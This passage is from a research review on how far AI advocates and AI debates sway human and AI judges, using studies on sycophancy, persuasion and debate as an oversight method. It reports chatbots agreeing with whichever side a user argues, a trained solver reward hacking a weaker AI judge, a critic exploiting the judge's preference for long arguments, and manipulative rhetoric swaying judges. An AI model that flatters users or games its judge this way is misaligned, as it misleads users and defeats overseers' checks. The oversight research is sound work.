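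Speaking second was a considerable advantage. Each pair held 290 sequential debates, so without an order effect the second speaker should have won about 145, and more than about 162 would have been surprising. The second speaker won far more than chance would explain in five of the six pairings, all except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. o3 won 76% of those debates overall, so the order could change fewer of the results.

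An experimenter who always let the advocate for refusing speak second would therefore measure the effect of speaking order along with that of the arguments. The sequential debates are also a limited test of swapping sides, because two models that had independently chosen opposite positions kept them when the debate was repeated.

The judge gave its more common answer to a question 85.9% of the time in sequential debates, 84.5% in simultaneous debates, and 77.7% when it heard a lone advocate. The number of verdicts can't explain the difference. The debates produced 12 or 24 verdicts per question, and a judge that flipped a coin would look less consistent with more verdicts, giving its more common answer 61% of the time over 12 verdicts and 58% over 24.

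### Neutral in conversation, partisan as judges

An AI judge's own leanings matter more if they are hard to see in advance. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) found in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, a study from Meta, that a model can answer a question neutrally and still take a side when judging it. They collected roughly 900 questions on which people disagree, from moral dilemmas and political controversies to whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Where they had data on people's answers, they generally kept only questions on which no more than 70% of people had chosen the same answer.

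The five models tested included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was the judge in the experiment on moral dilemmas. When the models answered on their own, they often called the questions debatable. When they compared a case for each side, they declared far fewer ties. They also took sides more often after debates on most types of question, including moral dilemmas and controversial topics. In scientific disputes with mixed evidence, such as whether cranberry juice prevents urinary tract infections, they tended to answer no.

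An experimenter therefore can't learn an AI judge's unaided verdict by chatting with it. A model that calls the agreement with China a difficult question with good arguments on both sides may still reject it most of the time when it has to rule. The experimenter has to collect the unaided verdict with the same instructions and answer options used after an advocate has spoken. The options matter because GPT-4o usually picked a side unless the researchers explicitly offered a neutral option.

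Radharapu and colleagues included no lone advocate, so the persuadability gap can't be calculated from their results. One of their set-ups looks similar, because the judge read one argument and scored it from 0 to 10, then did the same for the opposing argument. Models often gave both arguments the same score when both were well written. But a judge can score an argument highly without deciding in its favour. It could give 9 out of 10 to both speeches about the agreement and still always decide to refuse.

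They also conclude that judges stick to their initial stance whoever is debating. Their evidence is that each judge declared about the same share of ties when other models debated. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a judge could declare a tie in a fifth of debates every time and still pick different winners in the rest.

### Chatbots that agree with whoever is arguing

Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gap in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 play a user who argued with 13 chatbots, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The conversations were in Brazilian Portuguese and covered 38 topics, such as abortion, the death penalty, a wealth tax and free will. On each topic, the user argued for a claim in one conversation and against it in another, pressing harder over five turns. In a third conversation,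 the user was undecided and explored both sides.

The user is the lone advocate here, and the chatbot acts as the judge. Another model, Qwen3.5-397B, read each conversation and classified the chatbot's final reply as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing with it, neutral or a refusal to engage. Nogueira and colleagues call a chatbot sycophantic on a topic if it ended up agreeing with the user in both one-sided conversations. The median chatbot was sycophantic on 79% of topics.

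The gap is close to this percentage but not identical. If a neutral reply or a refusal counts as half a vote for each side, a topic contributes 100 points when the chatbot followed the user both times and −100 when it opposed the user both times. Most other topics contribute between −50 and 50, depending on details missing from the published totals. The table shows the resulting ranges for eight of the 13 chatbots.

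| Chatbot | Topics on which it followed the user both times | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% | 92 to 97 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 80 to 93 points |
| Sabiazinho-4 (the median) | 79% | 68 to 89 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 64 to 88 points |
| Grok 4.2 | 63% | 45 to 82 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 3 to 66 points |
| Kimi K2 | 24% | −17 to 59 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | −49 to 22 points |

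Claude Haiku 4.5 opposed the user in both conversations on 21% of topics, more than twice as often as it followed the user in both, so its gap may well be negative. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that training causes models to follow the user and that developers can reduce this tendency. The differences between models support this conclusion, though a chatbot that opposes the user whichever side they take isn't exercising good judgment either.

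Each side of each topic had only one conversation. When the researchers repeated 148 of these conversations with identical settings, the final reply received the same classification in only 79% of cases. A result for a single topic is therefore unreliable, but this variation matters less for averages over 38 topics.

### How much do the chatbot's opinion and the advocate's skill matter?

Nogueira and colleagues ran a follow-up on 55 combinations of chatbot and topic where the chatbot had stayed neutral with the undecided user. Claude Opus 4.6 argued each side once per combination and persuaded the chatbot in 92 of the 110 conversations. That implies a gap of 67 points if the chatbot took the opposite side in the other 18 conversations, and 84 points if it stayed neutral in them. Sabiazinho-4, a much weaker model, persuaded the chatbot in 85 of 110 conversations, for a gap of 55 to 77 points.

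They then took 200 combinations where the chatbot had expressed an opinion, and had the user argue only against it. Opus 4.6 reversed the opinion in 71% of these conversations and Sabiazinho-4 in 59%. These percentages aren't gaps, because the user argued only one side, and some of the opinions would have changed in a repeat conversation anyway. But they suggest that an advocate's skill matters more when the judge already has a view, since a weak advocate did nearly as well as a strong one when the judge had none.

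### Why is the gap so much larger than for the moral dilemmas?

The chatbots' median gap is well above the 45-point ceiling for the moral dilemmas, and above the gaps of roughly 15 to 35 points that most lone advocates achieved on questions with answer keys. The topics were more contested than many of the moral scenarios, but that can't fully explain the difference, because some chatbots came to agree with the user even on vaccines and evolution under sustained argument.

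The chatbots also had a different task from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was told to judge critically and announce a decision. They were talking to what seemed to be an ordinary user with strong opinions who never asked what they thought, so their classification depends on whether they conceded points or pushed back. Some of those concessions may have been politeness. In another set of conversations, where the user stated a position and repeatedly asked for the chatbot's opinion, the median chatbot followed the user on 50% of topics. That is still a lot, but it suggests that how the experimenter obtains the verdict can matter as much as the argument.

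Longer conversations also made the chatbots more compliant. In a sample of conversations in which the user argued without asking for an opinion, the share of replies on the user's side rose from 41% after the first turn to 78% after the fifth. Khan and colleagues found the reverse in their reading experiment, probably because judges there used the extra rounds to question the consultant, whereas here the extra rounds gave the user more chances to insist.

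These figures are a better guide to what happens when an official talks a question over with a chatbot for a second opinion. If she has already decided to sign, most of these chatbots would probably end up agreeing with her, and they would have agreed just as readily if she had decided to refuse. It would be a mistake to read the figures as the gap of an AI system set up to judge policy arguments.

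### People who discuss policy with an AI

There is extensive evidence on human judges, but it covers only half of the comparison. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals with one of six AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The 65 proposals covered subjects such as tax, voting, climate and chatbot regulation. A control group chatted with the same models about travel.

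Hewitt and colleagues had no answer key, so they used the results of deliberative polls to tell good influence from bad. In these polls, a random sample of citizens gives its opinions, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts and then gives its opinions again. People can accept this process as fair even if they disagree about which way opinion ought to move. If talking to an AI moves opinions in the same direction as deliberation does, that is some evidence that the AI's influence is benign.

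On average, the proposals that gained support after deliberation also tended to gain support after conversations with AI. The control group showed no such relationship. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. But unlike the deliberative polls, the AI conversations did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have given people the answers they wanted to hear, but the study did not test this.

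The models were discussion partners with no side to defend, so there are no two arms to compare and we can't calculate a gap. We also can't use the average change in an individual's opinion, about 1 point on a scale of 0 to 10, as a substitute. That average ignores the direction of the change, so it includes changes from people who would have answered slightly differently the second time anyway.

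The deliberative polls could still help interpret a gap. For each of the 65 proposals, an experimenter could have one group of judges hear an advocate for it and another group hear an advocate against it, then compare each group's final views with those of the deliberating citizens. A 30-point gap would mean something different if both groups ended up on the same side as the citizens than if one ended up far from them. The comparison wouldn't prove that the citizens were right, since the choice of briefing materials and experts could have influenced their views.

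### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models that were given a side to argue with skilled human persuaders. People in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the issues and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000.

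People who talked to an AI moved about 14 points further towards the policy than people who chatted about something non-political. The elite debaters moved people by about 8 points. None of the 275 individual human persuaders in the first two experiments was reliably more persuasive than the AI. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

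Hackenburg and colleagues describe a single preset stance on each of the ten issues and no group that heard the AI argue the opposite. If there was no such group, the 14 points measure persuasion in one direction, and the gap would be 14 points plus however far an AI arguing the other side could move people. Doubling the figure would be a guess. Costello and colleagues found nearly equal effects in both directions on conspiracy theories, but the debaters in Hackenburg's study had chosen the stances they expected to argue most persuasively, so the opposite case may have been harder to make. But if most people already leaned towards the policy, there was more room to move them away from it.

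In the experiment, much of the AI's influence came from writing more, and faster, than the human debaters. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its effect fell by about 4 points, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, this count predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

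If a word limit weakens the AI's case for each side by a similar amount, the gap shrinks by about 30%, even though the judge is no better at weighing arguments. People were also poor at noticing inaccuracies. Whether they felt that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect among those who replied had dropped from about 13 points to 2. A gap measured at the end of a conversation would therefore exaggerate the lasting change in people's opinions, but it is still the relevant measure for an official who has to decide on the agreement the same day.

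## Does debate narrow the gap?

When two copies of the same AI argue opposite sides of a question, swapping their sides leaves the debate unchanged, so the gap is zero for any judge. Two more informative questions are how far judges can still be swayed when one side has an advantage, and whether they reach better verdicts after a debate than after hearing a lone advocate.

The evidence for human judges is moderately encouraging. In the largest comparison, they were 10 points more accurate after a debate than after hearing a lone advocate. But manipulative rhetoric on one side of a debate can still produce a gap of about 17 points. Results for AI judges vary much more, and weak ones often gain nothing from debate. Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with answer keys. The gaps given here are again new calculations from published figures.

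### Exchanging sides in a debate

Suppose our official reads a debate between two copies of one AI about whether to sign the agreement with China. The copies write each round at the same time, without seeing each other's latest statement. If the experimenter swaps their sides, each copy writes the speech the other would have written, so the official reads the same debate. The wording would vary a little because AI output is partly random, but it would vary just as much if the experimenter reran the original debate. One set of debates therefore serves as both arms of the experiment, and the difference between them is zero by construction, even for an official who always chooses the answer printed first.

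When the debaters differ, exchanging their sides can change the verdict. For a debater X and its opponent Y, the role-swap gap, R, is

R = P(A | X argues A, Y argues B) − P(A | X argues B, Y argues A)

The role-swap gap is twice X's average win rate over the two sides, minus one, by the same algebra as for the persuadability gap. Suppose 66% of officials sign when the stronger AI argues for signing and the weaker one for refusing, and 46% sign when they swap sides. The stronger AI wins 66% of debates on one side and 54% on the other, an average of 60%, so the role-swap gap is 20 points. Suttle and Lillis's pairwise persuadability would be half of this, or 10 points. The lone advocate in the earlier worked example had a gap of 31 points. If that advocate was the stronger AI, adding the weaker opponent removed about a third of the gap.

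How much an opponent helps depends on how good it is. If the weaker AI made no arguments, the officials would in effect be hearing a lone advocate, and the role-swap gap would be about as large as the persuadability gap. The role-swap gap shrinks as the opponent improves and reaches zero when the two AIs are evenly matched. A very bad opponent might even widen it by discrediting its own side.

Identical AIs can also have unequal positions in a debate. The judge of the moral dilemmas tended to favour whichever AI spoke second. If one copy always speaks second and second speakers win 60% of debates, swapping the copies' sides produces a gap of 20 points. The experimenter can also optimise one side's arguments more, for example by choosing the best of many drafts for that side only. In some formats, one debater proposes an answer and the other criticises it. If critics usually win regardless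 of the answer, the verdict depends largely on which answer the experimenter chooses to have criticised.

### People with opposed beliefs about COVID-19

The best comparison with human judges is by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. From 650 candidates in the United States, they selected 34 judges with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. They gave a verdict before and after three rounds with either one GPT-4o advocate or two GPT-4o debaters, whom they could question. The analysis covers 448 sessions in each format.

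Judges were right 70% of the time after a debate and 60% after hearing a lone advocate. Rahman and colleagues also report the lone-advocate results separately for true and false positions, so the gap can be calculated. Judges were right in 84% of sessions when the advocate defended the truth and in 37% when it defended a falsehood, a gap of 47 points. The 95% interval is 39 to 54 points, though it is somewhat too narrow because each judge took part in several sessions. The gap is larger than any gap for human judges in the reading and quiz experiments.

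Judges kept their first verdict in 86% of sessions when the advocate agreed with it, but in only 40% when the advocate disagreed. This 46-point difference is almost the same as the gap calculated from accuracy, but calculating it doesn't require an answer key, so an experimenter could do the same for moral questions. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often triggered resistance, but judges gave way in 60% of the sessions where the advocate disagreed. They gave way more often when the opposing advocate was right (75% of sessions) than when it was wrong (51%).

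Judges with mainstream views were easier to sway than sceptics. Their gap was 58 points, compared with 35, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval 7 to 38 points). When the advocate argued against a correct answer, mainstream judges abandoned it 60% of the time and sceptics 39%. Perhaps people who distrust official accounts of the pandemic also distrust chatbots, but the experiment didn't test this.

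Both debaters were GPT-4o, so the gap in debate was zero apart from any effect of speaking order. The rise in accuracy doesn't prove that the judges had become harder to mislead, because even judges with a 47-point gap can be right up to 77% of the time. Changes in the judges' verdicts are better evidence. Mainstream judges corrected a wrong answer in about 15% of sessions, whether they heard a debate or a lone advocate. But they gave up a right answer in 23% of sessions with a lone advocate and 9% of debates, so debate helped this group only by causing fewer of these errors.

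Sceptics were only 4.7 points more accurate after debates than after hearing a lone advocate, a difference that could easily be chance. Across both groups, judges were overconfident in both formats, but less so after debates. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability they stated and what turned out to be true (lower is better), was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after lone advocates. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than judges did after hearing a lone advocate.

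### A smaller test on unfamiliar science

In a 2026 experiment on little-known science, such as mirror life, Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue every side. They collected 507 human judgments across five set-ups, and each person judged only one session. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). After hearing a lone advocate, judges went from 51.25% to 48.75%.

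These results suggest that debate works better, but they are weak evidence for a direct comparison. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people. The final accuracies differ by 9 points, with a 95% interval from −6 to 24, so the two formats might have been equally good. The debate group also started 10 points lower, and below chance, so part of its improvement could be recovery from an unlucky start. The COVID-19 experiment found a similar difference of 10 points, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but the smaller experiment alone would not establish that debate works better.

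The lone-advocate group's overall accuracy doesn't reveal its gap, because judges who always believed the advocate and judges who guessed would both be right about half the time.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a corrected belief carried over to a related question. For example, someone who had read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s might get a question about a crash in 2000. These judges were right 58% of the time, about the same as after a debate on the question itself, but with so few people this wasn't reliably better than guessing. Majority-vote accuracy rose from 43% before the debates to 62.5% after them. Letting people discuss the debate with each other didn't improve accuracy further.

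### AI judges fall back on what they believe

Carro and colleagues ran the same debates before AI judges, including Claude Sonnet 4, and sometimes instructed the judges to hold a true or false general belief about the topic. After hearing a lone advocate, judges given a true belief fell from 92% to 75% accuracy, and those given a false belief rose from 11% to 21%. The advocate argued for both statements in every pair, so these figures limit how large the gap can be.

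If an honest advocate never made the judges less accurate and a dishonest one never made them more accurate, judges with a true belief were right at least 92% of the time with an honest advocate. Their accuracy averaged 75% across the two kinds of advocate, so they were right at most 58% of the time with a dishonest one, and the gap was at least 34 points. It was at most 50 points, because accuracy with an honest advocate can't exceed 100%. The same reasoning gives a gap of 20 to 42 points for judges with a false belief.

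After debates, accuracy rose from 91% to 93% among judges given a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% among those given a false one. Without a lone advocate to follow, the judges relied on the belief in their instructions. This helps when the belief is true, but judges with a false belief were more accurate after hearing a lone advocate than after a debate.

Without instructed beliefs, the results depended on the model. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and fell by a similar amount after lone advocates. Three other commercial models hardly changed. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, fell from 72% to 48%.

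AI judges did better in the COVID-19 experiment. GPT-4o and a small Qwen model from Alibaba were both about 70% accurate after debates, the same as people. The Qwen model was about 52% accurate after hearing a lone advocate. GPT-4o reached 78.5% when Rahman and colleagues gave it a human participant's background and beliefs and told the debaters about them. AI judges also assessed claims about climate change, to check that the results weren't specific to COVID-19.

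### How able does an AI judge have to be?

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tried to identify which AI judges benefit from debate. In their format, one AI proposes a solution to a coding problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second AI decides whether it agrees and explains why, and a weaker judge labels the solution correct or incorrect. In the comparison format, the proposer defends its solution alone. The gap can't be calculated from this design because both AIs choose their own positions instead of being assigned a side.

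Compared with a lone proposer, debate raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The F1 score for correct solutions is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of solutions labelled correct that are correct) and recall (the share of correct solutions that are labelled correct).

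Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checks what the critic says instead of summarising it. The judge's ability to solve the task was a poor predictor of whether debate helped. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles but benefited from debate, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B could solve 59% of the coding problems and didn't. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, judges checked much less once a critic was present. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

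In June, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics and described the requirement as a minimum level of judge ability that depends on the subject. In their paper, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), debate now helped in five of eight pairings, including gpt-oss on mathematics, although debate had not helped the same pair on code. A debate researcher commenting on the post worried that macro-F1 might favour debate. Elasky and colleagues replied that ordinary accuracy had also risen in those five pairings, by between 2.5 and 11 points.

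They also wrote that the judge Claude Opus 4.5 always agreed with a lone proposer. They calculated that a judge that always agreed would have a macro-F1 of 0.378 in that experiment, but this judge has 0.615 in their results table. It must have disagreed with some proposers, so the claim is too strong.

The judge's instructions also mattered. On code, the advantage of debate for the larger Qwen pair was 14 points with the original instructions and 7 with simpler ones. Debate scores barely changed, and the advantage shrank because the judge became better at assessing a lone proposer. Simplifying the instructions therefore achieved half of the apparent benefit of adding an opponent.

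Even the successful judges may depend too heavily on the critic. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of this drop is expected because critics make more mistakes on hard problems. But in June the researchers suspected that the judge was mostly accepting the critic's opinion without checking it. In May, they had found that this judge did its own checking in 97% to 98% of the correct verdicts they reviewed after debates. Those figures don't cover its wrong verdicts, where a failure to check would matter most. If the judge does follow the critic whether it is right or wrong, anyone who could assign the critic's position would control many verdicts.

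### Does rebuttal add anything to hearing both sides?

A simpler alternative to debate is double consultancy, in which the judge reads a separate case for each side, with no rebuttals. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) compared several formats on the science-fiction reading questions. The advocates were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model, and the judge was GPT-4 Turbo with extra training on human verdicts.

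| Format | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lone advocate | One side | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side in a separate session, with the two results averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, without rebuttal | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides, with rebuttal | 77% |

Judges were 9 points more accurate with debate than with a lone advocate, and formats without any rebuttal produced 7 of those points. The other 2 may not be due to rebuttal either, because the debaters had trained for debate and the lone advocates had trained to persuade a judge without an opponent. Judges were as accurate with one-round debates, where nobody could reply, as with two-round debates.

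The last three formats all have a gap of zero by construction. In ensembled consultancy, the experimenter runs the lone advocate once for each answer and averages the judge's probabilities. The average is the same whichever session comes first, so averaging removes the gap even though the judge never sees the two sides together and may be just as gullible as before. The 4-point rise in accuracy shows that averaging can still help.

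Elasky and colleagues also tested what happens without rebuttals. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 when it saw the proposed solution alone, with the proposer's defence, with a critique, and with a full debate.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | With defence | With critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
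| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
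| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Continuing the debate after the critique never raised the score by more than 0.02. But the critic had read the solution before writing, so its critique was already a reply. These results show that one reply is enough, but not that judges do equally well with two cases written independently.

On mathematics, all three judges did worse when the proposer defended its solution than when they saw the solution alone. With gpt-oss, debate beat the lone proposer by 0.064 but was no better than showing the judge the solution alone, so the opponent only undid the harm caused by the defence.

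Rebuttal can also make a judge less accurate. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported an experiment in which two AIs each proposed a solution to a coding problem and the judge could accept both, one or neither. The debaters were GPT-5-mini and the judge was GPT-5-nano, both small models from 2025. The judge accepted 30% of incorrect solutions when it saw no arguments, 39% when each AI argued separately for its own solution, and 90% when the AIs could answer each other. When both solutions were wrong, the judge was right 62% of the time with separate arguments and 11% after a debate. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw each side handle the other's objections and concluded that at least one must be correct.

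Across all set-ups, debate did worse than the version without an opponent in 11 of 16 comparisons and better in only one. The researchers later replaced the two proposers with a single proposer and a critic, because the two proposers had little reason to engage with each other. The earlier failure is still a useful warning for policy questions. If two AIs defended rival drafts of the agreement with China and both drafts were bad, a lively debate could still convince the official to sign one of them.

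More rebuttal helped in one case. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found no advantage in letting an AI reply to its critic with their standard judge model. When they weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the reply made its verdicts more reliable. A judge that can't check a critic's claims presumably gains more from a rebuttal.

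### When one side uses manipulative rhetoric

The clearest measurement of a gap in debate comes from *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, Brown University, 2026). The researchers had AIs debate which of two suspects was guilty in each of four detective stories. They then rewrote one side's speeches in styles intended to exploit known biases in human judgment and left the other side's unchanged. The rewritten side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others. Each of 369 participants judged one debate and received a bonus for choosing correctly.

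Liu and colleagues report that the rhetoric shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it. They calculate this figure as half the difference between the two arms, so moving the rhetoric from one side to the other changes the verdicts by about 17 points, with a 95% interval from 6 to 28. This role-swap gap, between debaters who differ only in rhetoric, is about the same size as the gap for human persuaders in the quiz, although the judges in Liu's study heard both sides.

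The figure may be higher than typical attempts at manipulation would produce, because the researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI models towards the rewritten side and moved none away. But an AI trained to win debates would also keep whatever worked. Each of the four styles seemed to help the side that used it, though there were too few participants to be confident about any one style.

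Only 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulated side. They chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Participants answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, and someone who has just rejected a side may be more willing to call it biased, so this difference doesn't show that warnings would protect judges.

Judges were also right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If speaking order caused this 22-point gap, speaking first was an advantage here, whereas speaking second was an advantage on moral dilemmas. However, each story had a fixed speaking order, so this compares two stories with two others. If the culprits were easier to spot in the first pair, order might have had no effect. Averaging the two figures gives an overall accuracy of about 52%, so these debates didn't help people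 much, even ignoring which side was manipulated.

### When the AIs train to win

Training puts more pressure on a judge than a single debate does, because an AI can try thousands of arguments and keep the ones that work. Arnesen and colleagues trained some models to persuade the judge without an opponent and others to win debates. They trained the judge first, which had a large effect. Before this training, GPT-4 Turbo sided with the lone advocate 72% of the time, a gap of 44 points. Afterwards, it sided with an advocate that hadn't yet practised persuasion only 36% of the time, a gap of −28 points.

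As the lone advocate learned to persuade, its success rate rose from 36% to 50% and the gap rose from −28 points to zero, but the judge's accuracy did not improve. Training the debaters made the judge 4 points more accurate. The debaters learned to quote the story more, while the lone advocates quoted it less and repeated themselves. What the debaters learned also worked much better on a different judge, GPT-4o. Training against an opponent seems to have pushed the models towards arguments with more substance, even though the opponent's rebuttals contributed little to individual verdicts.

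The fully trained debater beat its untrained version 82.5% of the time. Arnesen and colleagues ran each question twice with the sides exchanged and counted a win when the judge's confidence in the debater averaged over 50%. A debater could therefore win every time by shifting the judge's confidence only slightly. Because the win rate measures how often the better-trained side had an advantage and not how large the advantage was, it can't be converted into a role-swap gap of 65 points by doubling it and subtracting 100.

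Kenton and colleagues trained much stronger models, from Google's Gemini 2.5 family, on mathematics problems. In their baseline, an AI wrote solutions and a weaker AI judge rewarded the ones it thought were correct. The AI soon learned to win approval without being right (reward hacking), and its rewards kept rising while its solutions got worse. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of collapsing, which matters more than the higher peak when there is no answer key to show when to stop training.

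This worked only with strict word limits on the critic. Without them, the critic learned to exploit the judge's preference for longer arguments and won almost every time. The solver and the critic were the same model, but they had different jobs, so the gap could still be large. If a critic wins whatever it attacks, the verdict depends almost entirely on which answer it has to attack, and the role-swap gap approaches 100 points. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also warn that persuasive but unsound arguments may be much harder to detect on subjective questions than in mathematics.

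### Measured gaps and accuracy results

The table lists the accuracy results separately from the gaps that can be calculated. "Zero" means the gap is zero by construction, apart from any effect of speaking order.

| Experiment | Judges | Gap with a lone advocate | Gap in debate | Accuracy with a lone advocate | Accuracy in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | People | 47 points | Zero | 60% | 70% |
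| Unfamiliar science | People | Unknown | Zero | 49% | 58% |
| Detective stories, with manipulative rhetoric on one side | People | Not tested | About 17 points | Not tested | About 52% |
| Unfamiliar science | Claude Sonnet 4 with a true belief | 34 to 50 points | Zero | 75% | 93% |
| Unfamiliar science | Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief | 20 to 42 points | Zero | 21% | 8% |
| Science-fiction stories | GPT-4 Turbo with extra training | −28 to 0 points | Zero | 68% | 77% |

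Debate between evenly matched AIs narrows the gap for human judges, because whoever assigns the sides no longer influences the verdict. The accuracy results suggest that people also judge somewhat better. The gap disappears in the same way for AI judges, but depending on the judge, they may reach a sounder verdict, fall back on an existing belief, or defer to the critic.

Nobody seems to have tested whether debate narrows the gap when one AI is stronger. That would require measuring how far the stronger AI sways judges when it argues alone and how far it sways similar judges when it faces a weaker opponent. The 17-point figure from the detective stories doesn't answer this, because no group there heard only one side. With the official's invented figures, distinguishing a 31-point gap from a 20-point gap would take about 600 judgments in each of four arms, more than twice as many per arm as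 in the COVID-19 experiment.

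## What does a narrowed gap show, and what does it leave unshown?

A narrowed gap shows that the verdict depends less on which side an AI was assigned to argue. It doesn't show that the verdict is more accurate, because a judge with no gap could be right 95% or 40% of the time. Finding out which requires other tests, and most of them bring back difficulties that measuring the gap avoids.

### Four judges with no gap

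The table gives invented success rates for an advocate on questions that have a right answer. A coin toss assigns the advocate's side, so the judge's accuracy is the average of the advocate's success rate on the true side and its failure rate on the false side.

| Judge | Advocate's success on the true side | Advocate's success on the false side | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flipper | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
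| Stubborn, with mostly right beliefs | 70% | 30% | 0 | 70% |
| Stubborn, with mostly wrong beliefs | 40% | 60% | 0 | 40% |
| Discerning | 95% | 5% | 0 | 95% |
| Moved but informed | 98% | 40% | 38 points | 79% |

Four of the judges have no gap. Three of them, the coin-flipper and the two stubborn judges, ignore the advocate. The fourth, the discerning judge, listens and nearly always sees which case is sound. The moved but informed judge believes a false case 40% of the time but almost never rejects a true one. An experimenter who chose the judge with the smallest gap would not choose her, although she is more accurate than the three who ignore the advocate.

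Suppose a new format reduces her gap from 38 points to zero. If this happens because false cases now succeed 2% of the time instead of 40%, her accuracy rises to 98%. If it happens because true cases now succeed only 60% of the time, her accuracy falls to 60%. If both success rates fall by 19 points, her accuracy stays at 79%. Without an answer key, an experimenter can't tell these outcomes apart.

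In all three, though, whoever chooses the advocate's side can no longer change the overall result, which is an improvement even if accuracy stays the same. Closing the gap from 38 points to zero also raises the maximum possible accuracy from 81% to 100%, but it lowers the minimum from 19% to 0%. A large gap therefore restricts accuracy to a narrower range than a small one does.

When two copies of one AI debate, the gap is zero by construction, so it reveals nothing about the judge at all.

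### When both debaters leave out the same thing

An error that affects both arms equally does not change the gap. In the earlier example of a debate between a stronger and a weaker AI, 66% of officials signed the agreement with China when the stronger AI argued for signing, and 46% signed when it argued for refusing. Suppose neither AI mentioned that companies could move their largest training runs to a third country, and that knowing this would have made officials 20 points less likely to sign in both arms. Had officials known, 46% and 26% would have signed, and the gap would still have been 20 points.

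Debate gives each AI a reason to mention anything that helps its side, so the AI arguing for refusing should raise the third-country problem if it knows about it. The danger that the problem goes unmentioned is greatest when neither AI knows about it, or when training has made both reluctant to discuss the subject. Neither AI has much reason to mention an option better than both signing and refusing. Using two different models helps only if they have different blind spots, and *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) cites research that found language models' errors to be strongly correlated.

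The effect of rhetoric that both sides use can cancel out of the gap in the same way. In the detective-story debates, Liu and colleagues could detect the effect of manipulative language because only one side used it.

### When the judge falls back on what she believed

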